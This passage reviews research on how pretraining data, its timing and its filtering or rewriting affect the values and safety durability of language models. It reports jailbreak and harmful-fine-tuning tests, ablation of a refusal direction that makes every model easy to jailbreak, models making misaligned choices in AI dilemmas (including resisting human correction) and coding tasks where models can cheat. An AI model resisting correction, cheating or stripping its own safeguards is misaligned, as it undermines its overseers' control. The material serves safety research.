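*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) reports that the order of training data affects a model's abilities. Training on abstract data before natural language improved later question answering. Inserting the same kind of data during language training helped less, and adding it afterwards didn't improve results on average, even at the best learning rate tested. Repeating the abstract phase at several points in language training had mixed effects.

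Early text might also leave the model with separate features for the material. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* makes this argument with the kind of two-layer linear network that Springer and colleagues used. Suppose that only the post-training data activates a certain feature, that the feature's correct strength is $\beta$, and that this data makes up a share $\alpha$ of the training mix. The feature's strength $s$ is the product of one weight in each layer. If the two weights start out equal, gradient descent changes $s$ at the rate

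$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2\alpha\,s\,(\beta - s).$$

The rate is proportional to $s$, so a feature at zero stays at zero. Without early exposure, the network can fit the post-training data only by changing features that other tasks also use, and later training on those tasks changes them back. Early exposure gives the network a feature that the later tasks never activate and therefore can't overwrite.

The same equation implies that the feature, starting from a small value $s_0$, takes a time of about $\ln(\beta/s_0)/(2\alpha\beta)$ to reach half its final strength. Halving the share $\alpha$ doubles this time, so the feature needs about the same number of relevant examples whatever their share of the mix.

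In the paper's theorem, an unlearned feature is exactly zero. If the feature is tiny instead, post-training can still build it, given enough steps. Weight decay could make this harder after long pretraining. If it shrinks each unused weight at a rate $\lambda$, the feature shrinks by a factor of $e^{-2\lambda T}$ over a pretraining time $T$, and the post-training time needed to grow it back increases linearly with $T$. The amount of pretraining could therefore limit late training in principle, but stronger weight decay in pretraining has made language models easier to fine-tune, so the effect probably isn't large in practice.

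The last argument is that pretraining covers a wider range of situations. A post-training set might contain a few hundred thousand conversations, mostly requests for help. Pretraining text includes court reports, forum quarrels, recipes and propaganda, and a value trained in all these settings is more likely to generalise.

### What early exposure does for capabilities

If the feature argument is right, seeing data early should help a model retain it, and *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* found that it does. The researchers pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, mixed with none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of a music dataset. They then post-trained every model on the full music dataset until it stopped improving, and fine-tuned it on chemistry. Right after post-training, the models had almost the same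 loss on music, regardless of how much of it they had seen in pretraining. After the chemistry fine-tuning, models that had seen more of the music in pretraining had forgotten less of it.

In that comparison the early models also saw more music in total, so the researchers fixed the total at one pass through the dataset and divided it between pretraining and post-training. Moving music into pretraining made the loss higher right after post-training but lower after the chemistry training. They conclude that the best split lies between the extremes, because the model fits the music mostly during post-training, while early exposure helps it retain what it learned. Replaying a little web text during post-training also helped, as did dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network while it trains.

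Specialised data can improve a model more when some of it is mixed into pretraining than when it is all saved for fine-tuning. Developers often save it because that looks like the cheapest way to use scarce data, a mistake critics call the finetuner's fallacy. In experiments with a billion-parameter model and 200 billion pretraining tokens, mixing in a few per cent of chemistry, music or mathematical proofs lowered the loss on that subject after fine-tuning by 0.8% to 2.0%. On proofs, the model did better than one three times its size that was trained on them only during fine-tuning. For music, replaying general text during fine-tuning did not fully make up for leaving music out of pretraining.

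Mixing in specialised data early can also hurt results. A music dataset of 30 million tokens worked better when it was added only in the last tenth of pretraining, because repeating so little text for the whole run led to overfitting. With a dataset ten times larger, the best share of the training mix fell from 10% in short runs to about 2% in runs longer than 240 billion tokens. That doesn't fit a rule that specialised data must make up a fixed share of the total to have an effect. A developer who writes value-related documents can avoid overfitting by writing more of them, though this costs more.

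All these results are about loss on text. A model can predict music notation well without having any disposition towards it, so the results support the case for adding values early only by analogy.

### Reflections in a tenth of the documents

Minder and colleagues directly tested inserting values early in pretraining. Their method, Synthetic Persona Pretraining, uses a constitution they wrote, which has 35 short articles on subjects such as privacy, deception and the concentration of power.

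1. A classifier scores every document in a 500-billion-token corpus for harmfulness. The researchers select all documents above a threshold, plus a random sample of the others with the same number of tokens. This gives 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the total.
2. A language model with the constitution in its prompt receives each selected document up to a random point and writes a short reflection on it in the first person, citing any relevant articles. The reflections average 53 tokens. Together they come to 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55% of the training mix.
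3. The researchers insert each reflection at that point, after a special marker that later opens the assistant's turn in chat. The model trains on the document and the reflection but not on the marker, so it doesn't learn to interrupt a text unprompted. They also block the rest of the document from using the reflection as context.
4. Post-training uses 300,000 conversations in which the assistant's answers have the same reflective style and cite the same articles.

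The half of the selection classified as harmful was milder than that label implies. When Claude Opus 4.6 re-scored 975 documents from the classifier's worst category, it rated only 2.7% as severe and 61% as benign. Typical false positives were safety data sheets and source code.

Writing the reflections took about 13,000 GPU hours, twice the 6,300 needed to pretrain the larger of the two models. That time depends on the number of documents, not on the size of the model that trains on them, so for a frontier model it would be a far smaller part of the total compute.

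At each of two scales, Minder and colleagues compared a model with reflections throughout pretraining (early), one with reflections only in midtraining (late), one with both, and two with none. For the late model, they brought back all the annotated documents in midtraining and computed the loss only on the reflections. The early and late models therefore trained on the same documents and reflections, and went through identical post-training. At the larger scale, both had about 3,400 times as many pretraining tokens as post-training tokens, so any difference between them can't be due to the data ratio.

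Two tests measured the models' values. The first has 678 questions, each with four plausible actions, only one of which fits the constitution. In one question, where a town wants more households to compost, the correct action is to publish the landfill figures and let people decide, and one of the wrong ones is to hang door tags that shame households for not taking part. The second test consists of the two-choice AI dilemmas described earlier, such as the fabricated drug trial. Neither the reflections nor the conversations targeted these dilemmas. The table shows the early model's lead over the late one.

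| Test | 1.7B parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3B parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned choices in unseen dilemmas | about 4 points | 19 points |
| Constitution questions, hardest third | about 7 points | 14 points |
| Constitution questions, all | 9 points | about the same |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | level or slightly behind | level or slightly behind |

At the larger scale, the early model answered 66.7% of the constitution questions correctly, compared with 55.2% for the model without reflections. When ranking values, models with early reflections put truthfulness and justice highest, while the others preferred learning and creativity, which the constitution doesn't mention. However, the ranking covers only 16 values, and no single model's agreement with the constitution differed significantly from chance.

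The early models did worse on one kind of risk. In dilemmas about whether an AI should accept human correction, the model with no reflections made the fewest misaligned choices. None of the 35 articles deals directly with that subject, and some, such as the one on autonomy, could be read as favouring resisting correction.

### Scale, timing and what else differed

The most striking result is that the gap grew from 4 to 19 points, but any of several differences between the two scales could be responsible. The larger model had nearly twice as many parameters, five times as many pretraining tokens, about five times as many reflections and a different architecture. At the smaller scale, all five models chose the misaligned option between 62.7% and 67.0% of the time, so there was hardly any effect to compare.

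The gap seems to have widened because early reflections started to work at the larger scale. The early model did better than the untreated model by about 2 points at the smaller scale and 18 at the larger, while the late model did 1 or 2 points worse than the untreated model at both. Since late reflections had no benefit at either scale, the widening gap doesn't support the ratio argument that late text loses its influence as pretraining grows.

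Timing is a less certain explanation for the difference between early and late reflections. Each version was trained only once, and the confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. The late version's final stage was also unusual because its loss was computed only on the reflections and it lasted 72,895 steps instead of about 25,000. It took more steps because each annotated document took up a whole training sequence.

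That restriction on the loss may matter a lot. In another experiment at the smaller scale, Minder and colleagues kept the reflections throughout pretraining but removed the loss on the harmful documents that the reflections commented on. The model's constitution score fell close to the untreated model's. Reflections may therefore work best when the model learns a document and the comment on it together. The late model had learned the documents too, but much earlier and without the comments. A late version with the loss on both documents and reflections would show how much of the 19 points is due to timing.

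Third-person reflections and plain summaries of the documents barely improved the constitution score, which suggests that not just any extra synthetic text would have worked. Writing reflections only on harmful documents, or only on benign ones, also weakened the effect.

### Connecting the persona to the assistant

Most of the early model's advantage appeared only after post-training. At the end of pretraining, it made 2.8 points fewer misaligned choices than the untreated model and scored 52.1% to 49.3% on the constitution questions, a lead that could easily be due to chance. After both models received the same post-training, its lead was 18.2 points on misaligned choices and 11.5 points on the constitution questions.

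Minder and colleagues explain this with the persona selection model. They propose that the reflections add a suitable character to those the model can play, and that post-training then has to attach the assistant to that character, a step they call persona binding. To test this, they post-trained the models on the same prompts with the original answers, which lack the reflective style. The early model's extra gain on the dilemmas then largely disappeared. Results on the constitution questions and jailbreak resistance depended much less on whether the post-training answers matched the style of the reflections.

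The late model had trained on the same constitutional reflections as the early model, and much more recently, but it gained nothing on the dilemmas. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the early model learned more from the answers just because their style was familiar from tens of millions of documents.

The chat format can matter too. In a preliminary report on the smaller models, Minder, Jiao and colleagues found that early reflections reduced successful jailbreaks by about 60% when post-training used the same assistant marker as pretraining, but had no such benefit when the marker was different. In the final paper, the marker had only a small effect on the paper's measures. The final paper also didn't confirm the preliminary finding that early reflections protect against jailbreaks better than late ones.

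One experiment tested whether the assistant could pick up a principle from pretraining without being post-trained on it. The researchers removed every conversation that cited a given article, post-trained on the rest, and then asked questions to which the article was relevant. Across five articles, the early model cited the excluded article at an average of 21% of its normal rate. The one article it never cited was also very rare in the pretraining reflections.

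The untreated model couldn't have cited the missing articles, and never did, because it had never encountered them. The 21% therefore shows that something learned in pretraining carried over into the assistant's answers. But a model can cite an article without acting on it, as Baines and colleagues found with a clerk that could recite its charter while ignoring it. The 21% also means that about four fifths of the citations disappeared when post-training left the article out.

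### Values and refusal respond differently

The early model kept its lead on values across large changes in the post-training data. Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety prompts from 0% to 60% of the 300,000 conversations. At every setting, the models with early reflections scored higher on the dilemmas and constitution questions, and adding safety prompts had little effect on either score. Jailbreak resistance, by contrast, improved sharply with the first 5% of safety prompts and only slightly after that.

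The paper concludes that pretraining determines a model's values. Its sweep over the amount of post-training data is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the added prompts were mostly harmful requests and jailbreak attempts. Training on up to 180,000 examples of how to handle such requests didn't teach a model what to do about a fabricated drug trial, but training on the same number of examples about dilemmas might have.

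Changing the finished models produced the same split between refusal and values. When the researchers deleted the direction in the network's activations that controls refusal, every model became easy to jailbreak, and those trained with reflections lost the most resistance. The early models also did worse on values than before, but still better than the others. Replacing the chat format with a plain dialogue also broke refusal but barely affected values. The researchers suggest that reflections may give a model a cleaner internal representation of harm, which would also be easier for an attacker to find and remove.

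The hardest test was further training on 60,000 chemistry examples. Values weakened in all the models, although the models trained on early reflections kept their lead. The success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training, equal to 5% of the chemistry data, preserved refusal better than billions of tokens of early reflections had. It kept the success rate at about 2% and also prevented most of the loss in values.

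Some of the early model's apparent loss of values after the chemistry training came from its becoming worse at answering in the required format. It scored only 40% on the constitution questions when it had to answer with a single letter, but about 56% when it was given the start of a sentence to complete. The single-letter test alone would have greatly overstated the loss of values.

None of these models went through reinforcement learning, and Minder and colleagues list the survival of persona binding under it as an open problem.

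### When to begin safety training

Even if refusal gains little from early reflections, it might gain from early text that deals with refusal itself. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when such text was introduced. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text for the first 0%, 20% or 60%. They then added material made from harmful web pages, using methods developed for an earlier model, SafeLM. This material included rewritten pages that explain the danger, dialogues with refusals and, in some runs, pages with warning tags. A fourth model was trained only on safe text throughout.

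With ordinary sampling, the models that started 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining gave the fewest harmful answers, both before and after instruction tuning. After an epoch of fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. Starting at the first token worked best only with a decoding method that discards continuations the model predicts are likely to lead to a warning tag. An early start also made it easier to use the model's internal activations to distinguish harmful text from harmless text.

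Early exposure may therefore help a model recognise harm more than it helps the model refuse. The decoding method turns recognition directly into behaviour, which would explain why it works better with an early start. An intervention that starts at the first token also runs for 2.5 times as many tokens as one that starts 60% of the way through, so the comparison doesn't separate timing from quantity. But the models with the most safety text weren't consistently the safest, so quantity can't be the whole explanation.

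In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to check continually for harmful content. They divided pretraining documents into passages of about a hundred words and used a small classifier to add a label after each one, marking it as safe or identifying the kind of harm. The text ends after an unsafe label, so the model learns to stop there. Post-training used the same format, and the finished model labels its own answer every few sentences.

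This habit can also be taught in post-training alone. A model with verdicts in both pretraining and post-training identified 91% of unsafe responses. One with verdicts only in post-training identified 80%, with slightly fewer false alarms. The habit survived fine-tuning on harmless mathematics in both models. Fine-tuning on harmful examples soon removed it from the model with verdicts only in post-training, but it lasted much longer in the other model. This is some of the clearest evidence that early practice makes a behaviour persist, although the model with early verdicts also had far more practice in total.

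The persistence depended on help from the developer. Li and colleagues assumed that the developer controls the fine-tuning service and can add about 30 of the original post-training examples to the customer's data and start each answer with the marker that opens a verdict. Removing these measures raised the rate of unsafe answers from zero to 21% after harmless fine-tuning, and from 7% to 80% after harmful fine-tuning. Someone who downloads the weights could easily remove the habit.

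In tests on models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, those given verdicts only in post-training improved quickly at classification as they grew, although they never caught up. Li and colleagues suggest that, for larger models, adding verdicts only late in pretraining might keep much of the benefit. In the experiments with reflections, by contrast, the advantage of starting early grew with model size. A large model may need fewer examples to learn a narrow skill such as spotting unsafe text, while early reflections on values may help only once a model is capable enough to apply them to an unfamiliar dilemma.

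### Whether protective text has to come last

Lu and colleagues found that the same safety text protected refusal much better when it came last, which seems to conflict with the case for starting early. Much of this conflict comes from comparing different outcomes. Lu and colleagues found no consistent effect of order on values. Minder and colleagues found that starting early helped with values, but that late text was enough for resistance to jailbreaks. In the music experiments, the advantage of starting early was in task loss.

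Lu and colleagues compared placing safety text in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining with placing it in the 500 million before those. In the experiments with reflections, verdicts and staggered starting points, the material continued to the end of pretraining once it had begun, so their results can't show that early text works without late text.

After fine-tuning on mathematics, Sam and colleagues' models refused best when the safety material had started 20% of the way through pretraining rather than 60%, although both models saw it until the end of pretraining. So recent exposure may be necessary for refusal, but not the only thing that matters.

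The results on values also conflict. When Tice and colleagues added their documents only at the very end, the finished model chose the misaligned option just 2 points more often than one trained with documents throughout. Adding reflections late did not improve results on the dilemmas. The most likely reason is that the two sets of training texts differ in how closely they match their tests. The documents by Tice and colleagues matched their questions closely, so a model could apply them almost directly. The reflections comment on ordinary web pages, so the model has to work out what they imply for an AI making its own choice. Early training may be needed mainly for that kind of generalisation. Testing both sets of models on both sets of questions would be an easy way to find out.

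Testing whether early values persist by themselves requires a model trained with reflections only in the first nine tenths of pretraining. None of these studies trained one. Doing so at the scale of the 3-billion-parameter model would take about 6,300 GPU hours, and the reflections already exist.

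## Filtering, rewriting and labelling pretraining data

Developers can also change the ordinary text in the corpus instead of adding documents to it. This allows a direct test of whether corpus size limits how long a value instilled in post-training lasts. If two models train on the same number of tokens but on different text, and then go through the same post-training, corpus size can't explain any difference in how well the value survives further training.

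Researchers have tried removing text about an unwanted subject, rewriting harmful text so that it explains the harm, and keeping the text but labelling it as undesirable.

### Good and bad sentences

Korbak, Shi and colleagues ran an early test of labelling in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. The "human preferences" were ratings of each sentence by automatic scorers, such as a classifier for offensive comments. The method that worked best overall, conditional training, put one marker before each sentence that scored well and another before each sentence that scored badly. The model still learns to predict offensive sentences, but only after the bad marker, so users start it off with the good one.

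Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Discarding low-scoring documents also worked well, but on two of the three tasks it reduced the model's general ability more than any other method did.

Korbak and colleagues also tried starting the feedback late, after ordinary pretraining on half or nine tenths of the tokens. On the task of avoiding personal information such as phone numbers, the model with feedback throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for feedback in the last half and 0.0023 for feedback in the last tenth. Late feedback did worse even when it covered as many tokens as the ordinary pretraining before it, a ratio of 1 to 1. But the late models also saw fewer scored sentences, which could explain the gap without any effect of timing. The researchers later fine-tuned models on language-understanding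 tasks to measure their abilities, but they don't report whether those models still avoided offensive or private text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect of the feedback lasted.

### Removing documents

The strongest evidence that a change to pretraining data can withstand later training concerns knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered pretraining data in two stages to try to keep models with 6.9 billion parameters from learning facts related to biological weapons.

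1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 biology papers on sensitive subjects. After some pruning, this gave a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Software then flagged every document that contained at least two of them.
2. A small classifier read the flagged documents and let the harmless ones back in.

The strict version skipped the second stage and discarded everything the first stage flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. A milder version used the classifier in midtraining and discarded 4.96% of the midtraining documents. The filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text so that they trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered model, 550 billion. Even running both stages on all the data added less than 1% to the training compute.

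The test was a public set of multiple-choice biology questions, used as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. Many of the questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On the rest, the model trained on unfiltered data scored 43.2%, and the two trained on filtered data scored 34.7% and 33.9%. Random guessing would score 25%. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the two trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Scores on unrelated subjects hardly changed.

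They then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant papers over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this better than models with post-training safeguards, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

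The 305 million tokens are only about 0.055% of the original training, and someone who can run 100 steps can probably run many thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find it harder to get expert material. Producing the benchmark and its associated datasets cost more than $200,000.

The protection failed when the information was in the prompt. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one when they were given a paper's abstract along with a question about it. Circuit breaking helped here, but no defence held up when a model was fine-tuned and also given a passage containing the answer. The researchers also trained models on false biology, hoping to make the ignorance last longer. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the benchmark.

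### Removing single tokens

Discarding a whole document because of a few unwanted sentences wastes the rest of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as the unwanted subject and tried to preserve biology, a neighbouring one.

To find the medical tokens, the researchers picked out about 600 medical features from a sparse autoencoder for an existing model. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of them. They used these labels to train a small classifier to classify tokens across the whole corpus. The classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, because a word such as "virus" may concern medicine or computer security.

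The paper tests two ways of filtering medical tokens. Loss masking lets the model read the tokens as context but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

Removal made the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, only as good at predicting medical text as a model trained on unfiltered text with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting compute about 30-fold. Both effects grew with model size.

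Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. The model trained with removal needed 13 times as many tokens as a model that had learned medicine and then gone through unlearning, a kind of post-training meant to erase knowledge. The model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many as the unlearned model. Under every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to pretraining compute, to recover the knowledge. So the later training needed to reverse an intervention is not a fixed fraction of pretraining, even for knowledge.

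### Rewriting harmful text

The main test of rewriting is SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and used a language model to add context to pages scored 1 to 3. For example, the model turned a page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. Pages scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, and then articles explaining the ethics of the case. The rewritten pages alone came to more than 100 billion tokens, nearly twenty times as much text as the aligned documents that Tice and colleagues spread through training.

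Maini and colleagues also labelled harmful text by inserting a warning tag at random positions, with the tags making up 5% of the text's length. SafeBeam, the decoding method that Sam and colleagues later borrowed, uses the tag to discard half of the candidate continuations at each step.

Before any post-training, an ordinary model completed 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained model. Instruction tuning that included refusals brought the rate close to zero for every version. The differences reappeared after fine-tuning on school mathematics:

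| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unmodified text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages scored 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus ethics articles | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags | about 8% |

Removing the harmful pages made refusal slightly less persistent, while rewriting them made it more persistent. The models had the same size and training settings and almost the same post-training, so the drop from 38.8% to 20.0% is good evidence that the content of pretraining data matters independently of its volume. Sam and colleagues, who trained every model on 600 billion tokens, also found that training only on safe text produced the least safe base model under ordinary sampling.

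The tags' contribution is harder to judge. Li and colleagues, who trained models to label their own text every few sentences, point out that SafeLM's tags are much less effective without the SafeBeam decoding method, so some of the last drop may come from SafeBeam. Early exposure to the tags did help, though. When they appeared only in instruction tuning, the rate after mathematics training was about 30%.

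These figures are compatible with elasticity. The ordinary model went from 44% to near zero and back to 38.8%, and the safety-pretrained one ended near its starting point of 11%, as we would expect if fine-tuning returned each model to its pretrained behaviour. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the base models completed text while the finished ones answered requests, and models with similar scores can have different weights. But even if elasticity explains the results, the text in the corpus determines what the model returns to. The result is therefore evidence against a limit set by corpus size alone, but not against every form of elasticity.

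A later comparison, *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found an even larger advantage for SafeLM when it and the ordinary SmolLM2 received the same safety post-training. Fine-tuning on mathematics then raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.2% to 0.8% for SafeLM and from 2.6% to 14.2% for SmolLM2. The researchers also replaced part of the mathematics data with unsafe answers and tested both models on requests from the same source. SmolLM2 gave harmful answers 57.4% of the time when 10% of the data was unsafe, while SafeLM did so 23.2% of the time when 20% was unsafe and 40.8% when 40% was.

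This comparison doesn't hold pretraining constant. SmolLM2 scored 49.6% on a broad test of knowledge, while SafeLM scored 26.6%, barely above guessing. In the original experiment, the model trained on unmodified text also scored only 27.4%, so most of the gap probably reflects SmolLM2's stronger general pretraining. Shang and colleagues, however, treat the gap as a possible downside of safety pretraining.

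They also found that a standard model, SmolLM2, can acquire some of SafeLM's durability after pretraining, through on-policy distillation with SafeLM as the teacher. When the distilled model was then trained on mathematics, harmful requests succeeded 5.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a model given ordinary safety post-training instead. The advantage disappeared when a fifth or more of the later training data was unsafe.

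### When some toxic data helps

If removing harmful text can weaken safety training, adding some might strengthen it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text. They added posts from 4chan, an unmoderated forum, in amounts ranging from 0% to 25% of the data.

Their explanation starts from the fact that a network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some features share directions. They define the entanglement of a feature $i$ as its largest overlap with any other feature,

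$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with some useful feature, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also shifts the useful feature by 0.8. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve features, rare features were more entangled than common ones, and adding examples of them reduced the difference. A model that has seen more toxic text may therefore represent toxicity more separately, so that a developer can suppress it with less damage.

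The language models' results were consistent with this account. Simple classifiers applied to the internal activations recognised toxic text about one percentage point more accurately on average in the model trained with 25% forum posts than in the clean one. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* had already reported in 2023 that filtering out toxic text makes models worse at recognising toxicity as well as less likely to produce it.

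The table shows toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100, measured with prompts designed to provoke it. Steering shifts the model's activations away from the toxic direction during text generation.

| Method | No forum posts | 10% forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

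Models pretrained with forum posts were more toxic than the clean model before correction but less toxic after it. Under steering, toxicity was lowest with 10% forum posts and rose at higher shares, though it stayed below the clean model's. With DPO, every share from 5% to 20% gave lower toxicity than no forum posts, and the best score on these prompts was 26.9, at 15%. Adding forum posts barely helped with supervised fine-tuning. Strong steering brought the toxicity score down to 2.6 in the model with forum posts, but it also hurt general prediction more than in the clean model.

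Li and colleagues recommend finding the best share of forum posts by experiment. It may be quite different for a much larger model. They report that, under strong steering, automatically generated jailbreaks succeeded 38.5% of the time when the pretraining data included forum posts and 46% when it didn't. With 200 prompts, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Adding forum posts increased total data by up to about 28%, so this experiment doesn't hold data volume constant. It also measures how easily a developer can correct a model, not whether the correction lasts. The same separation might make it just as easy to increase toxicity again. Lower entanglement might also explain why misaligned documents helped Tice and colleagues' model when they were included throughout pretraining, but not why similar documents did harm when they were introduced late.

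### Missing facts and existing preferences

Filtering reduced knowledge of biology but made refusal slightly less persistent. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because knowledge of biology depends on precise facts, which a model can't supply if it hasn't read the few documents that contain them. Offensive language or willingness to help with a crime doesn't require such detail, so a model can piece it together from text that remains in the corpus.

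In one test, Maini and colleagues' model trained on filtered text withstood fine-tuning on harmful answers only slightly better than the unfiltered model, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. Similarly, most of the benefit of Tice and colleagues' blocklist for text about AI disappeared after post-training. The filtered corpus still contained many descriptions of human deceit and ambition, which a model could apply to an AI.

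Restoring a body of knowledge means teaching many separate facts, and learning one often helps little with the next. A preference is a choice between options the model already understands, so a small shift in their odds can change its behaviour across many situations. A model taught to prefer honesty, for example, still understands how to lie. In the experiment with the AI clerk, 164 contrary examples reversed most of the effect of 190 million tokens of documents about fairness. In *Deep Ignorance*, training on 305 million tokens didn't fully restore the missing biology. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the difference between restoring knowledge and changing a preference makes the durability of filtering poor evidence that values added in pretraining will be equally durable.

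Removing knowledge of a topic from pretraining data can make it easier to teach a model to refuse questions about that topic. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The models trained with token removal refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

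They argue that this is consistent with the results on toxicity. After token removal, the model only has to distinguish material it has learned from material it hasn't. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words, so to recognise it the model has to understand what those words mean together. The filtered models were also poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. They could learn to refuse all medical requests, but to help a worried patient and refuse a poisoner, they would need to understand both requests.

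## Whether more or different post-training can close the gap

Only the developer of a base model can filter or rewrite its pretraining data, so anyone who starts from a finished base model has to work with post-training. If the data ratio strictly limits how well values persist, more post-training data should help because it lowers the ratio, but a better method with the same amount of data should not.

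The prediction about method is a stronger test than the prediction about volume, since almost any theory of learning implies that more relevant data will help.

### Supervised fine-tuning settles stances early

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through post-training. They asked a series of checkpoints 550 questions on 11 contested topics and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. They define a model's value on a topic as its average probability of taking each stance.

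Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) moved these stances quickly. When Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 points. The share came within the margin of error of its peak in the first 9% of training steps. When the same model trained on Alpaca, neutral answers rose by only 1 point and supportive ones by 15. These shifts matched the data, since 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. People mainly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so they may not realise that they are also teaching opinions.

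Preference optimisation then usually changed less. On UltraFeedback, a popular set of preference pairs, three methods lowered neutral answers on immigration by 10 to 17 points. One of the methods, SimPO, which resembles DPO but has no frozen reference model, raised support on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect of this stage minimal, which seems too strong given these shifts.

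They suggest that preference data often can't move values because the better and worse answers take the same stance. The DPO objective depends on the log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. If $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the stances of the better answer $y_c$ and the worse answer $y_r$, that log splits into two terms:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi(y_r)} = \log\frac{\pi(s_c)}{\pi(s_r)} + \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid s_c)}{\pi(y_r\mid s_r)}.$$

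When both answers take the same stance, the first term on the right is zero. Training can then make the better answer's style or level of detail more likely without directly favouring any stance, however many such pairs the developer adds. The stance may still shift indirectly, because the same weights affect both terms.

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues generated answers on opposite sides of 9,453 prompts and trained models to prefer one side. When Llama-3-3B was trained to prefer answers supporting immigration, DPO raised its support by 53 points and SimPO by 15. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that penalises departures from the starting model, didn't change its support. When the model was trained to prefer answers against immigration, DPO moved it only part of the way towards opposition, and PPO lowered its support by 2 points. Weakening PPO's penalty allowed larger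 shifts.

The base model and the preference data were the same for all three methods, so the data ratio can't explain why one moved the model's stance by 53 points and another by none. But Bhatia and colleagues didn't test whether the change survived further training. The strict limit concerns persistence, so this result alone doesn't refute it.

### Olmo and Gemini after supervised fine-tuning

DPO had a clearer effect on values in Olmo 3. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, measured how the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model ranked its values at successive training stages. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO.

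Sun and colleagues could predict much of the change during DPO from the data alone. For each preference pair, they subtracted the model's internal activations on the worse answer from those on the better one, then measured how far the difference pointed in the direction associated with each value. The predicted changes had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But most of the actual change came from the model refusing less often, and they think their method may mainly detect this simpler tendency.

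This fits the explanation that preference training needs a contrast between the paired answers. Olmo's preference pairs apparently differed in whether the assistant complied, so DPO could shift refusal and the values that go with it. Lu and colleagues also found that DPO for general helpfulness can make a model refuse much less often. A stage that hardly changes a model's opinions on immigration may therefore still change its willingness to refuse.

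At a much larger scale, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with copies of their base models that had only gone through SFT. The tests covered alignment dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and coding tasks where the model could cheat. The researchers also ran 50,000 anonymised user prompts through the models. The SFT-only and production models scored very similarly, which the researchers hadn't expected. They caution that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

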